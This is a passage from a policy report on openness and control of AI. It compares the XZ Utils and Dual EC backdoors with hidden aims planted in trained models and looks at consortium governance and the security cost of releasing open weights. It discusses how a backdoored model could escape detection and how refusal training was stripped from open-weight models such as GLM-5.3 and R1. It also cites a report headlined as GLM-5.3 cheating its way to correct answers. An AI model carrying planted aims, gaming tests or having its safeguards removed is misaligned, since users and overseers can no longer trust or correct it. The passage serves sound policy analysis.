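Most of the backdoor was in the public source code, disguised as compression test files. The instructions that activated it were only in the release packages that Jia Tan uploaded for Linux distributors to build from. Such packages often differ slightly from the public source for harmless reasons, so this difference did not look suspicious. On an affected server, the backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands without logging in. Jia Tan published the first release that contained it on 24 February 2024.

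### Chance and openness in the discovery

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A tool that checks how programs use memory also showed errors. Freund traced the delay to XZ Utils and found that the release files contained a line missing from the public source. He alerted Linux distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

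Chance played a large part in the discovery. Freund describes himself as "not a security researcher" and was not looking for a backdoor. If Jia Tan had written faster code, Freund might have had no delay to investigate. The disguised files had been public for weeks, but no one recognised them because a compressed file looks meaningless to a reader. Fewer people were also examining the code than the number of users suggests. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the final phase of the attack, compared with 322 people who took part in the project after the discovery.

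Once Freund was suspicious, openness let him investigate without asking anyone, and other specialists soon joined in. A customer with a closed product could also have noticed the slow logins, but would probably have had to ask the supplier to explain them. Here the supplier was Jia Tan, who had already responded to the memory errors with a release that was supposed to fix them. Lins and colleagues note that many of the experts who analysed the attack think similar ones are possible in closed software, where fewer people could investigate.

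Debian went back to an older version the day Freund reported the backdoor. The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. Lins and colleagues suspect a well-funded organisation because the attack took so much time and skill, but this does not prove that a state was responsible.

### Detection and correction in the two cases

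| | Dual EC | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| What was public | The method and its points, but not how the NSA chose them | The source code and the release files, which differed |
| Who reviewed it | Standards committees and outside cryptographers | One main volunteer, a few other developers and the distributors |
| Time to detection | Specialists found the possible backdoor by January 2005, before NIST's standard appeared | 33 days after the first affected release |
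| What forced correction | Leaked documents, more than eight years later | Freund's message, within a day |

Specialists examined Dual EC much more carefully than XZ Utils and found the problem before NIST published its standard, yet Dual EC took far longer to correct. One reason is that Freund could point to malicious code, while the cryptographers could show only that someone might hold a key. NIST treated the lack of proof that anyone did as a reason to do nothing. Another reason is that Linux distributors could withdraw XZ Utils on their own authority, whereas a company that wanted to use different points in Dual EC risked losing its certification.

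International participation did little to protect the formal process, since ISO adopted Dual EC before NIST did, but it did bring in independent critics, including the Norwegian and Dutch researchers. A consortium that wants to benefit from such critics has to give their objections some weight in its decisions, even when the critics cannot prove that anyone acted in bad faith.

In both cases, the public record also did not show who was behind the contribution. Participants at a meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) stressed the importance of knowing who develops and supplies software, whether open or closed. Lins and colleagues discuss requiring maintainers to prove their identity, but warn that attackers can steal identities or bribe their owners. Naming contributors also endangers some of them, such as those who write privacy software that their government opposes.

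### Choosing constants openly

Designers can rule out a number like d by generating a standard's constants through a procedure that anyone can repeat. They publish a starting value, hash it and turn the result into a point. Because they cannot steer the hash towards a particular point, they have no practical way to learn how the resulting point relates to P. NIST's standard already described such a procedure for Dual EC, but according to Kelsey it seems never to have been used.

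Felten suggests that NIST could have chosen new points at a public ceremony. Another remedy he describes is to put every output through a calculation that nobody can reverse. This would have made d useless and also protected customers against software companies that chose their own points to plant a backdoor.

A party that chooses the starting value can try many and keep the one it likes, as with the random seeds used in training. The NSA supplied the starting values for some of the curves in another NIST standard. Felten calculates that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency would have needed about a million attempts to find one. He knows of no evidence that it did this. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) shows that the effort such manipulation takes depends on what the public will accept as a reasonable choice.

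### Rebuilding programs from their source

Reproducible builds let anyone rebuild exactly the same program from its source code. If someone tampers with the program on the supplier's computer, independent rebuilds will not match the supplier's version. Hatta notes that free-software projects, including Debian, have worked on the practice for over a decade. The XZ attack gave them another reason to adopt it.

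Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped the attack. The distributors built their programs from Jia Tan's release files, so anyone who repeated the build from those files would have got a matching program with the same backdoor. To catch the backdoor, the rebuild has to start from the public source. Lins and colleagues looked at 61 Debian packages that internet servers depend on and found that only 10 used release files generated automatically from the public source. For another 9, they could not work out exactly where the code came from.

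Lins and colleagues recommend that projects generate release files automatically, following public instructions. Jia Tan would then have had to put the instructions that activated the backdoor in the public source too, where other developers might have questioned them. Because those developers had already overlooked the disguised test files, the researchers also recommend that projects publish the commands that create such files and run those commands when the tests begin, instead of storing finished files that nobody can read.

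### What carries over to trained models

That last recommendation applies closely to AI, because a model's weights are also a file that nobody can read, and the training data and code are what created it. Hatta's 2026 proposal extends reproducible builds to AI systems through seven requirements:

1. The developer lists every input exactly, including the full training data and the software versions.
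2. Repeating the training gives identical weights or, if that is impractical, weights within a stated tolerance.
3. The developer specifies the chips and software needed to repeat it, or supplies software that removes the differences between chips.
4. Independent organisations repeat the work and publish hashes of their results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change.
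6. Those changes leave the system's later versions just as open to checking.
7. The whole scheme is affordable, for example because it starts with small models and allows checks of samples.

Hatta regards the sixth requirement as an unsolved research problem. The proposal mainly concerns future systems that can improve or copy themselves. Those that governments use in areas such as procurement would have to meet at least the first four requirements. The ministry's railway model is not such a system, but Hatta thinks the first five could apply to existing AI too, with enough technical effort. The tolerance in the second requirement would leave the same room for cheating as proof-of-learning did. The fourth addresses the main failure of the many-eyes argument, which is that people who are free to check something often assume someone else has.

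The proposal could also help check whether a host is running the published model. Hatta cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that made a model give identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs but reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. If a host and a ministry both used such software, the ministry could check whether the host's answers exactly matched the published model's, instead of relying on statistics.

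Other parts of the XZ case do not apply to AI models. Freund found a line of code that specialists could read, whereas a mismatch between two sets of weights shows that something changed but not what the change does. There would probably be no delay to notice either. The XZ Utils backdoor took extra time because it added code, but a model with a planted aim can perform the same number of multiplications as a model without one, using slightly different numbers.

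A trained model is also harder to repair than source code. After the attack, Collin reviewed almost three years of Jia Tan's changes, and the project could remove the malicious ones. But deleting tainted examples from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the developers have to retrain it from a checkpoint that was not trained on them.

Openly chosen constants also help less with AI models, since a public draw can set a model's random numbers but not its training data. People have to choose the data, and others have to judge whether the choice was fair.

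The question that NIST's staff wished they had asked also needs changing for AI. A rule against any system that could contain a backdoor would exclude every large language model, since nobody can yet show that any of them is free of backdoors. NIST could easily have applied such a rule because its standard included three other random-number generators. An AI consortium can still ask whether it could remove a possible hiding place at a reasonable cost. In the railway case, it could have specialists from another member country write a second set of tender assessments, train one version of the model on each set, and compare how the two versions score the same bids.

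## Who controls an international open initiative

In the railway case, country A could block a correction with a single vote, however much the consortium published. The outcome depended on the consortium's rules for ordering a new version and on who had the money and machines to train it.

Control of an international project consists of at least eight separate powers: to admit members, provide money, provide computing power, appoint staff, choose data and training methods, inspect the work, delay a release, and leave with a copy. A partner can dominate the project through one or two of these even if every file is public. Supporters of international projects argue that partners with different interests will watch one another, and that nobody can make a model serve their own purposes if it has no single owner. Both arguments assume that power is spread about as widely as participation.

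### How one partner can dominate

Country A could start by inviting into the consortium six states that buy their railways from it on credit. The consortium would then have twelve members and look more international, but A could probably count on seven votes, including its own.

Large funders often want votes in proportion to what they pay, which can give them more power than the percentages suggest. Suppose the original six partners either have one vote each, or A has 40% of the votes and the others 12% each:

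| Voting rule | What A needs to pass a proposal | What the others need to pass one without A |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | 3 allies | 4 of the 5 |
| A has 40%, simple majority | 1 ally | All 5 |
| A has 40%, two-thirds majority | 3 allies | Impossible |
| One vote each, unanimity | 5 allies | Impossible |

Under a simple majority rule, A, with 40% of the votes, decides the result in 30 of the 32 ways the other five members can vote. Each of the others decides it in only 2 of 32. A two-thirds rule stops A from winning with one ally but gives A a veto, because the other five have only 60% between them. To have a two-thirds rule without a single-member veto, the consortium would have to limit each member to a third of the votes.

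A funder can also get its way without voting. If it pays its share one year at a time, its partners have to consider before every dispute whether opposing it could lose them next year's money.

The owner of the supercomputer has similar leverage. It can say that no computing time is free to repeat a training run before spring, and that may well be true. Its technicians could also replace the model with a doctored one. The partners could protect themselves by reserving computing time in at least two countries in advance for audits and repairs.

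Staff appointments matter because members vote on only a few of a project's decisions. No council of governments could have debated each of Marin's roughly 100 post-trained versions. The people who choose the examples and compare the versions have most of the practical authority over training. If A supplies the consortium's data manager, and that person expects to return to A's transport ministry, the partners may approve every annual plan without influencing how the model is trained.

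Everyone can read a public file, but inspectors may also need to question the contractor who supplied it, test a model before release, or have part of the training repeated. If each of these steps requires a majority vote, A and its allies can block it. A better rule would let any single member order an inspection and pay for it from a common budget.

Delaying a release should also be easier than approving one, since no one can recall open weights. For example, a release might need four of six votes, while any two members could suspend it for 60 days. Two members could abuse this to obstruct a sound model, so the rule would need a limit on repeated suspensions. The railway consortium's unanimity rule had the opposite effect, because it protected a version the consortium had already released.

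### When partners check one another

Suppose each of country A's five partners examines the tender data separately and has a 30% chance of noticing the tilt. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83%

If three of the five assume that someone else is looking, the figure falls to 51%. If all five rely on the same adviser, it is only 30%, and if the adviser comes from country A, it may be close to zero. Adding members therefore helps only if they check for themselves.

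They also need a reason to report what they find. A partner that makes its own signals has a strong motive to report the tilt. A partner that buys its trains elsewhere may want the consortium to overlook a slant in the model's farming advice, and the two governments could agree not to report each other. Partners who compete in the same industry are likely to be better monitors than partners who merely come from different countries.

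### BigScience, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

BigScience, the research workshop that produced BLOOM, began in 2021 and lasted about a year. It had many contributors, but its computing power came from a single supercomputer, Jean Zay, near Paris. French public agencies provided the computing time through a grant worth about €3 million. The title of one of the workshop's papers, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), refers to this computing budget, which largely determined how big the model could be. Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing site, coordinated the work.

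Control over data was more widely shared. The organisers began with some of the world's most widely spoken languages, then let any group of three or more fluent participants add another if the group agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. BLOOM was trained on 46 languages, including Basque and Yoruba but not German, Russian or Japanese. Volunteers therefore had influence that people who never joined lacked.

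BigScience had no obvious national agenda, so it was not a hard test of mutual monitoring. It also left no permanent council with a duty to repair BLOOM. Someone who found a planted aim in the model today could correct it in a copy, but would have to pass on the licence's use restrictions and persuade users to switch to the corrected version.

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus. ETH Zurich runs the centre, and the Swiss federal government is the main funder of both universities, so Switzerland provided most of the money, machines and staff. A ministry in another country that uses Apertus has no vote on the next version. But the Swiss team released Apertus in full under a permissive licence, so the ministry can continue developing it without Swiss approval. This gives the ministry more freedom to leave than members of many formal partnerships have.

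OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, started in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. Charles University in Prague coordinates it. The European Union agreed to pay €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget, and the project depends on European public supercomputers for its large training runs. An official in Brussels who wanted to plant a hidden aim in the models would still need help from the people who handle the data. The official could more easily influence the project openly, by deciding what the next grant pays for.

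The grant is easier to enforce than a declaration of principles because the participants sign a contract. Under the EU's standard terms, the funder can reduce or end payments to participants who break their obligations, including any obligation to publish their data. This power also makes the participants dependent on the funder.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country had announced it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*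 (2026) by China's state broadcaster (央视新闻), bringing the total to 37.

*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises the agreement to establish WAICO. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, and it is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a principle of "extensive consultation". The summary gives no rules for voting, contributions or appointing the head, which would be much better evidence of who controls the organisation than its stated aims are.

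According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that links post-Soviet communications authorities, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an "open-source ecosystem". Training models is not among them, and if WAICO doesn't build a joint model, China could hardly use it to plant an aim in one. China could have more influence through standards, as the NSA did with Dual EC. If WAICO recommended a safety test that Chinese models passed easily, or if members' procurement rules required systems that met its standards, a technical choice made in Shanghai could affect ministries in dozens of countries.

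Even if each signatory had one vote, giving China less than 3% of the total, the other members might depend on Chinese engineers to explain the proposals and on Chinese computers. China's action plan of 17 July offers affordable computing services to developing countries and proposes an international open-source community with jointly written compliance and safety rules, as described in 經濟通's *中國發布《人工智能合作發展行動計劃》，鼓勵共建國際人工智能開源社區* (2026). A country that needs those services has a reason to limit its objections to the rules.

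China presents WAICO as open to everyone and as its own achievement. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling it "a major move by China" to answer the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the same event that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Many of the signatories have little influence over American or Chinese AI companies, so even a weak vote could be an improvement. A seat also lets a government see proposals early and object in public. But it won't help a government much in finding a hidden aim unless the government has specialists who can examine the models.

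An opinion piece published by Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread open models can also "meter" them. This is less of a threat for models countries have already downloaded, since WAICO cannot take the files back. But China could restrict newer versions, computing time or technical help. The piece also notes that Chinese authorities have taken different positions on open source. Xi encouraged it without conditions, the planning ministry tied it to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

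Host countries usually grant international organisations some legal immunity, which could protect WAICO's staff and files from local pressure. That immunity would not cover the Chinese companies whose models members are likely to use, so Hindustan Times' objection that models in China must follow the state's content rules would still apply to those models, however fairly WAICO was run.

### Declarations on open AI

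On 4 November 2026, the World Internet Conference released an initiative on open AI at its annual summit in Wuzhen. The initiative contains 18 proposals under four headings, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026): openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness.

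Some of the proposals address real imbalances of power. The initiative warns that computing power, data and talent are concentrated in a few countries and companies, according to a summary by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026). It calls on countries to build shared pools of computing power and data, and to create a seed fund for open-source projects. A shared pool could give small partners the machines they need to check or repair a model, but whoever ran the pool would decide who could use it and for what.

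The initiative is not binding. *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (刘, 2026), a review of the summit, reports that it "calls on" governments, international organisations, companies, technical communities and the public to treat openness as a starting point for governance.

The World Internet Conference, which issued the initiative, is less international than the summit, which drew guests from 138 countries and regions. It became an international organisation in 2022 and is based in Beijing. Five of its six founders are Chinese, according to China Daily (2025): two national internet bodies, a research laboratory, and the companies Alibaba and Tencent. The sixth is GSMA, a global association of mobile phone operators. Alibaba's chairman gave a keynote speech in Wuzhen in favour of open source. His company has released more than 470 open Qwen models, which users have downloaded over 4 billion times,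 according to 经济日报's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026). Alibaba has a large commercial interest in the initiative's proposals, though this doesn't make them wrong.

China launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative in July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). At the February 2026 summit, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which supports open-source AI where appropriate and relies on voluntary cooperation. Rivals can agree on such a text partly because it doesn't require them to publish datasets or admit inspectors.

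A treaty can legally bind the states that join it, a grant contract binds the institutions that take the money, and a licence binds the people who use a model. National law binds companies, which is why China's content rules affect a Chinese model's answers more than any declaration about openness does.

Speakers in Wuzhen also made suggestions that could strengthen inspection. John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance, called for shared tests and certificates that institutions in different countries trust. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said that developing countries should assess the risks of AI even if they have little computing power, and should train their own specialists through international cooperation. Those specialists could help a country make much better use of its vote in an organisation like WAICO.

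### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Some researchers want countries to build advanced AI together in one laboratory, which they often compare to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's 1953 convention deals with several ways one member could take control. Each member state has one vote in the council, although richer members pay more. Staff may not take instructions from governments. CERN must also publish its results or make them generally available, and may not do military work.

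CERN is an imperfect precedent for AI because publishing a measurement of a subatomic particle gives a rival state little advantage, whereas publishing a powerful AI model could give it a great deal. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" therefore drop the openness that made CERN attractive. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a highly secure laboratory that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states could still check one another from inside, but outsiders could not examine the model, and a dissatisfied member could not leave and continue the work elsewhere without breaking the ban.

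MacAskill and Hadshar consider a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, gave members votes according to how much they invested. The American company Comsat started with about 61% of the votes and also managed the satellite system. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share of the votes at 40%, and important decisions needed support from several members.

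The two precedents show why it is hard to agree on voting rules. A country with most of the world's AI chips has little reason to join a laboratory where small states can outvote it, but without that power, small states have little reason to trust the laboratory. Intelsat persuaded the leading country to join by letting it dominate at first. That may have been acceptable for satellites, which relay other people's messages. It is more dangerous for a model that gives advice, because an aim planted early on could survive into later versions, even after the votes became more equal.

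Critics also expect a joint laboratory to be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members, including the European Union, China, Russia and the United States. When they signed its agreement in 2006, they planned to start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 the project scheduled the start of research for 2034. Faulty components and the pandemic caused some of the delay, as did having members build parts in their own countries and ship them to the site. AI companies release new models every few months, so a laboratory that took even two years to agree on a dataset would probably lose its users to companies that disclose less.

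The most serious objection to a single laboratory, as far as hidden aims are concerned, is that it creates a single point of failure. If all six countries in the railway consortium replace their separate models with one, a successful attacker reaches six governments at once. The countries also lose an easy way to notice a problem, because they can no longer compare answers from independent models. Supporters can reply that one well-funded laboratory could afford better security and more inspectors than any small state. A compromise would be to share computing power, data and inspectors, but have at least two teams in different countries train separate models.

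### Continuing from a copy

A partner who loses a vote in an open project can take the published files and continue alone, which programmers call forking. The threat of forking can also restrain a dominant partner, but only if the other partners have the resources to continue alone.

Suppose the railway model costs $20 million a year to maintain, and six countries share the cost equally, at $3.3 million each. A country that leaves alone has to pay the full $20 million, $16.7 million more than before. If Country A's five partners leave together, each pays $4 million, only $0.7 million more. Country A can therefore treat one partner quite badly before it leaves, but has to be careful not to give all five a reason to leave together.

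The cost of repairing a copy depends on where the aim entered. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of word fragments it reads. As a rough guide, treat the 10 million chip-hours allocated to Apertus and related research as the cost of reading its 15 trillion fragments once, and assume a price of $2 per chip-hour. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples to correct DeepSeek's R1. If a similar correction for Apertus used as many examples, with 1,000 fragments each, it would take about 300 chip-hours:

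10,000,000 × 460,000,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 307

| Where the aim entered | What the owner of the copy has to do | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Write a new one | None |
| Post-training, with a bias that examples can correct | Train on corrective examples | $600 |
| Last tenth of pretraining | Go back to a clean checkpoint and repeat the rest | $2 million |
| First tenth of pretraining | Repeat nearly everything | $18 million to $20 million |

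The $600 leaves out most of the cost, because people have to write the examples, try several versions and test the result. A small country could still pay for the repair, but it could not easily pay to repeat most of pretraining, especially for a model much larger than Apertus. To do that, it would also need a checkpoint from before the tainted data, the remaining training text and a licence that allows changes. A project that publishes only its final weights gives members a much weaker right to leave.

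Many useful changes to a model don't require pretraining. In Uganda, the former Google scientist Ernest Mwebaze used Alibaba's Qwen to build Sunflower, which gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages (Xinhua, *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision*, 2026). He chose Qwen partly because it was cheap and easy to adapt. Adapting a model this way gives its new owner control over the later stages of training, but the owner still inherits whatever the original developer put in.

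Copying the project cannot correct an aim that nobody has found, and it doesn't give the departing members the original project's future improvements. They can copy each new release and repeat the repair, but they have to check each time whether it still works. If they don't copy new releases, their version slowly falls behind, and users have to choose between a trustworthy model and a more capable one.

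In the railway case, any of A's partners could train a corrected copy within weeks, because the hidden aim came from a few thousand post-training examples. But the transport ministry could not use that copy for the current tender without changing its rules.

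## Security and competition costs of full release

Full release lets a country leave a consortium with its own copy of the model, but it also makes the same files available to criminals and hostile intelligence services. This hardly matters if the model can only compare railway bids. But most large language models are general tools, and one that can write a ministry's software can often help someone break into it. The security risk of releasing a model therefore depends on what the model can do and on what people could already do without it.

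Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that releasing some of the most capable models might soon do more harm than good, and proposed other ways to gain some of the benefits of openness. Companies have since released the weights of models far more capable than any that existed then.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close a customer's account, improve its safeguards when someone gets round them, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, these options are "lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

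A model's weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. A developer can't recall weights it has released, because deleting its own copy doesn't affect the others, and their owners can pass them on. Governments can't easily recall them either. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that American export controls on chips cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and that China's rules for AI services give the Chinese government no power over copies held abroad.

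Full release also makes hidden aims harder to correct. If a railway consortium found a hidden aim in a model it had released, it could publish a corrected version, but some ministries would not hear about the problem and would keep using the old one. A company that hosts its own model could replace it for every customer at once.

Post-training adjusts a model's weights so that it is likely to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can adjust them again. Perplexity and Microsoft did this openly to remove R1's political refusals, and people with worse intentions can remove safety refusals the same way. According to AISI, refusal training is often easy to reverse. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that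 the model could still do most of its normal work.

Attackers may be able to use an open-weight model without retraining it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

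GLM-5.3 may be less skilled than some of its scores suggest. In separate tests, Irregular asked it to find flaws planted in open-source programs, and code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. Memorized code would be less help to an attacker targeting software unfamiliar to the model.

Developers also can't see what people do with a model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. The report also rates 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Only 3% of the 375 biology tools surveyed have any safeguards.

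### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

An attacker gains less from removing a model's refusals if the model never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot AI tried this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

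On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeded about nine-tenths as often as the unfiltered version. It also beat its predecessor. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports a score of only 57.1% on the same test for GLM-5.3, the model that worried Anthropic. Filtering made Kimi less dangerous than it would have been, but progress in general programming more than made up for the loss.

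The result comes from one model and one test. Filtering may work better in fields that overlap less with ordinary skills. A programmer who can repair a security flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs, whereas few everyday tasks require detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. However, someone with the weights can train the model on the filtered material if they can find it elsewhere, and a fully open project makes this easier by publishing its training code and checkpoints.

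Filtering also creates a gap in the published record. Inspectors looking for a hidden aim want to know what the developers removed, because a filter described as a safety measure could also remove criticism of country A's signalling companies. Publishing the rejected text would let them check, but it would also give the public a well-organised collection of dangerous material. A project could publish the filtering program and a fingerprint of the rejected text, and let only trusted inspectors read the text.

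### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders can work on repairing the weaknesses it could exploit before open models gain the same ability.

The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open model in that field in October 2026, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

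| Estimate | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the smaller estimates understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work.

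A model's overall rank is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is in a particular area. Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but scored far behind them on a British cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

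AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests defenders have lost some of their preparation time. A model that is half a year old can also still be very useful to attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Open software projects have always published fixes this way, and they may now have to deliver them faster.

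### Risk compared with the alternatives

An open model can be dangerous without its release making the world much more dangerous. Marginal risk is the difference that a release makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with arguing that developers should compare the risk of an open model with that of its substitutes. An attacker who can't get one model may use an older open model, a textbook or a closed model with imperfect safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. Closed access is therefore far from secure, but the provider may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

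Some commentators conclude that withholding models has become pointless. A June 2026 Lawfare newsletter argued that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, "moot". In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz ridicules this reasoning as a case for releasing a more capable model because a less capable one is already available. He estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed models, and more likely six.

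Comparing each model only with the last can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each new open model makes attackers 5% more capable than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, but after ten releases attackers are 63% more capable. A developer therefore also has to consider whether the next company will use its release to justify another.

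However, marginal risk is currently a weak objection to the projects that publish the fullest records. Their models, such as Marin's Snowball, trail the best open-weight models, so an attacker would have little reason to choose them over Kimi or GLM. The objection will become stronger if fully open models catch up.

Marginal risk also differs among the parts of a release. If the railway consortium had started from a base model that anyone could already download, publishing its contractor's tender assessments would give attackers almost nothing new. Inspectors would also have the best chance of finding the hidden aim in those assessments. A government that withholds such data on cybersecurity grounds should have to explain how an attacker would use it.

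### A model of who is delayed

Withholding an AI model helps only if it delays people who would misuse it. Commey's welfare model considers three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies, can steal a withheld model, train their own on its answers or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders include the many people who maintain and protect software, often with little money.

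Each group i finds an adequate substitute at a rate λᵢ per year, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λᵢt). If the model is worth qᵢ to that group, releasing it immediately adds, on average,

ΔCᵢ = qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

With Commey's baseline rates, and a model equally useful to everyone (q = 1), the release has these effects after one year:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Capability added by release |
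|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Indefinite | About 1 |

Release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. But release helps opportunistic attackers most, so this result is not enough to decide whether a developer should release the model.

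To compare policies, Commey adds up their effects over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy, competition and the ability to audit the model. H(t) is the yearly harm, which rises faster as attackers' advantage over defenders grows. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years, and I is a one-off penalty, included because nobody can recall a released model.

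Commey compares four policies: keeping an AI model permanently under the developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before public release, releasing it immediately with safeguards, and releasing it immediately with almost none. With the baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years scores −1.07, immediate release with safeguards −1.11, permanent control −1.46, and release with almost no safeguards −1.96. Experts can remove the safeguards, but they are still useful in Commey's analysis because they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse.

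Commey then varied 13 of the inputs and tried 2,048 combinations. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, release with safeguards and permanent control nearly tied, at 33.4% and 32.3%.

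The argument against withholding rests on the assumption that sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Nobody has measured either rate, and Commey says the values are illustrative. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders, reversing the result. The ranking also depends heavily on how much benefit Commey assigns to open access. Permanent control ranked first 31.5% of the time when that benefit was in the lowest quarter of its range, compared with 6.5% in the highest quarter.

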